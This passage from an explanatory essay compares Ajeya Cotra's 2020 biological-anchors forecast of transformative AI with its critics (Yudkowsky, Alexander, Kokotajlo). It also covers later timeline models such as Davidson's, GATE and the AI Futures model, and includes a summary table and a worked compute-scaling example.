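Whether reasoning models count as a 2020 method matters little for an upper bound, but it matters for a central estimate, because a forecaster might count the same gain twice.

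Chips that are running a model for users can't train the next one at the same time. If developers used so many chips to run reasoning models that their training runs grew more slowly, the computation for Cotra's route would become available later. But that would be an error in her forecast of spending, and revenue from those users could also pay for more chips.

### Disagreement about the record

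In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, Alexander finds that no paradigm shift has occurred. Researchers can still express most improvements as a multiple of training computation, and the trends Cotra relied on have mostly continued. He considers the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 interesting but much smaller than the kind of discovery he understood Yudkowsky to be predicting. He attributes the error in Cotra's date mainly to the rate of algorithmic progress she assumed.

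Alexander gives Yudkowsky credit for a different part of the argument. Yudkowsky had reasoned that either deep learning would succeed quickly or, if it was going to take until the 2050s, people would find a better method first. Either way, the date would be earlier than Cotra's. Alexander thinks the first possibility is happening.

Yudkowsky's essay fits this outcome better than a simple prediction of a new paradigm would. He wrote that deep learning might remain the leading method until the end, but only if the end came before 2030, and that if human-level AI arrived as early as 2025, it might come by a route some researchers already knew. Cotra's definition would probably count such a route as a 2020 method, so her forecast would have included it but misjudged how much compute it needed. Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed most about the longer term. Yudkowsky was confident that the route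 would be unfamiliar if human-level AI took until 2040. Karnofsky saw no good reason to be so confident, since deep learning had produced most of the previous decade's breakthroughs.

Alexander goes too far when he says that the anchor with a horizon of seconds is "ruled out" because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours and still aren't transformative. Cotra's horizon measures the time until feedback in training, which is still very short on average for today's reasoning models. Their success on hour-long tasks is therefore consistent with the short-horizon anchor, whose median requirement is far more computation than was used to train them.

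Yudkowsky has since written that his critique was clearly correct in retrospect. He blames Open Philanthropy for sponsoring and citing the work more than he blames Cotra for writing it, and he doubts that anyone could build a sound forecast on it. Others have replied that the report was open about its uncertainty and that Cotra soon revised her view. By 2022, her median forecast had moved to 2040.

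Kokotajlo disagrees with Yudkowsky about the framework. As he remembers it, he went through Cotra's spreadsheet when the report was new, changed each input to what he thought was right, and got a median of around 2030. He had replaced the six anchors with his own distribution for the computation required. Yudkowsky responded that if the same method can produce either 2030 or 2050, the answer is coming from the forecaster's intuition. Kokotajlo answered that using the model had changed his intuitions.

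Yudkowsky has a point, since nobody has measured the requirement and a forecaster can choose it fairly freely. His objection is weaker against the other inputs, for which forecasters now have data. Crox's rerun of Davidson's model used such data and also gave 2030.

If transformative AI arrives around 2030, Cotra's central estimate of 2050 will have been about 20 years too late, though still correct as an upper bound. Even an upper bound that loose is evidence against the common belief that transformative AI is nowhere close, which is how Karnofsky meant to use it. It would have been less useful for answering Open Philanthropy's original question of whether transformative AI was plausible within 10 to 20 years.

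### What later forecasts used instead

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy keeps Cotra's training requirement and explicitly includes the allowance of two to five years of research in its definition. Davidson also states the assumption that developers will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) within the current paradigm, which Cotra tried to avoid assuming. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

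He needs that assumption because he mainly wants to know how long it will take to go from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them. His best guess is that training the second kind takes 10,000 times as much effective computation as training the first, although he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. He expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on chips and algorithms, and his median estimate for the transition is about three years.

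Cotra's argument about easier routes doesn't apply to the length of the transition. A new method might make the 20% level much easier to reach but full automation only slightly easier. Both dates would then come sooner, but the gap between them would be longer.

Davidson's median date for AGI is 2043, compared with 2053 for Cotra's method, although both use the same distribution for the training requirement. The difference comes from larger budgets, the automation of research and the possibility that a huge amount of run-time computation could make up for weaker models. Like Cotra, he leaves out data and environments.

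*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which Kokotajlo helped to write, says that Epoch AI's GATE model also takes its computation requirement from the biological anchors method and adds the automation of research. GATE's median settings give a date of 2034. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* keeps Cotra's comparison of required and affordable computation but gets the requirement from Epoch's Direct Approach framework, which uses scaling laws for language models instead of biological quantities.

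| Forecast | Source of the requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | Biological anchors | Transformative AI around 2050 |
| Davidson (2023) | Cotra's distribution | AGI around 2043 |
| GATE | The same method | AGI around 2034 |
| Direct Approach | Language-model scaling laws | High chance of transformative AI by 2050 |
| AI Futures model (December 2025) | Trend in the length of coding tasks | Fully automated coding in the early 2030s |

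The AI Futures team replaced the brain comparison because they thought better evidence was available in 2025. They extended the trend in METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective computation a much more capable system would need. They guessed what task length would correspond to their first milestone, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff.

As an invented example, suppose the milestone requires handling tasks 1,000 times longer than current systems can manage, and each doubling of task length takes four times as much effective computation. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so the milestone would require 4¹⁰, or about a million, times today's effective computation. The actual model also allows later doublings to be easier, since a system that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have no finite limit on this scale. It includes the effect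 of AI on the pace of research and the possibility that investment or chip production will slow.

This approach avoids much of the difficulty with 2020 methods. METR tests finished systems, so the trend already includes any gains from reinforcement learning and longer thinking, and forecasters don't have to decide whether someone in 2020 could have invented either one. But the forecast depends on a single set of mostly programming tasks and on a guess about what task length is enough. The team acknowledges that benchmark trends sometimes break and that benchmarks are only a proxy for real-world ability.

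Data is still a problem. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, moved his own median forecast for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly because data might be a bottleneck and partly because the model might contain unnoticed mistakes.
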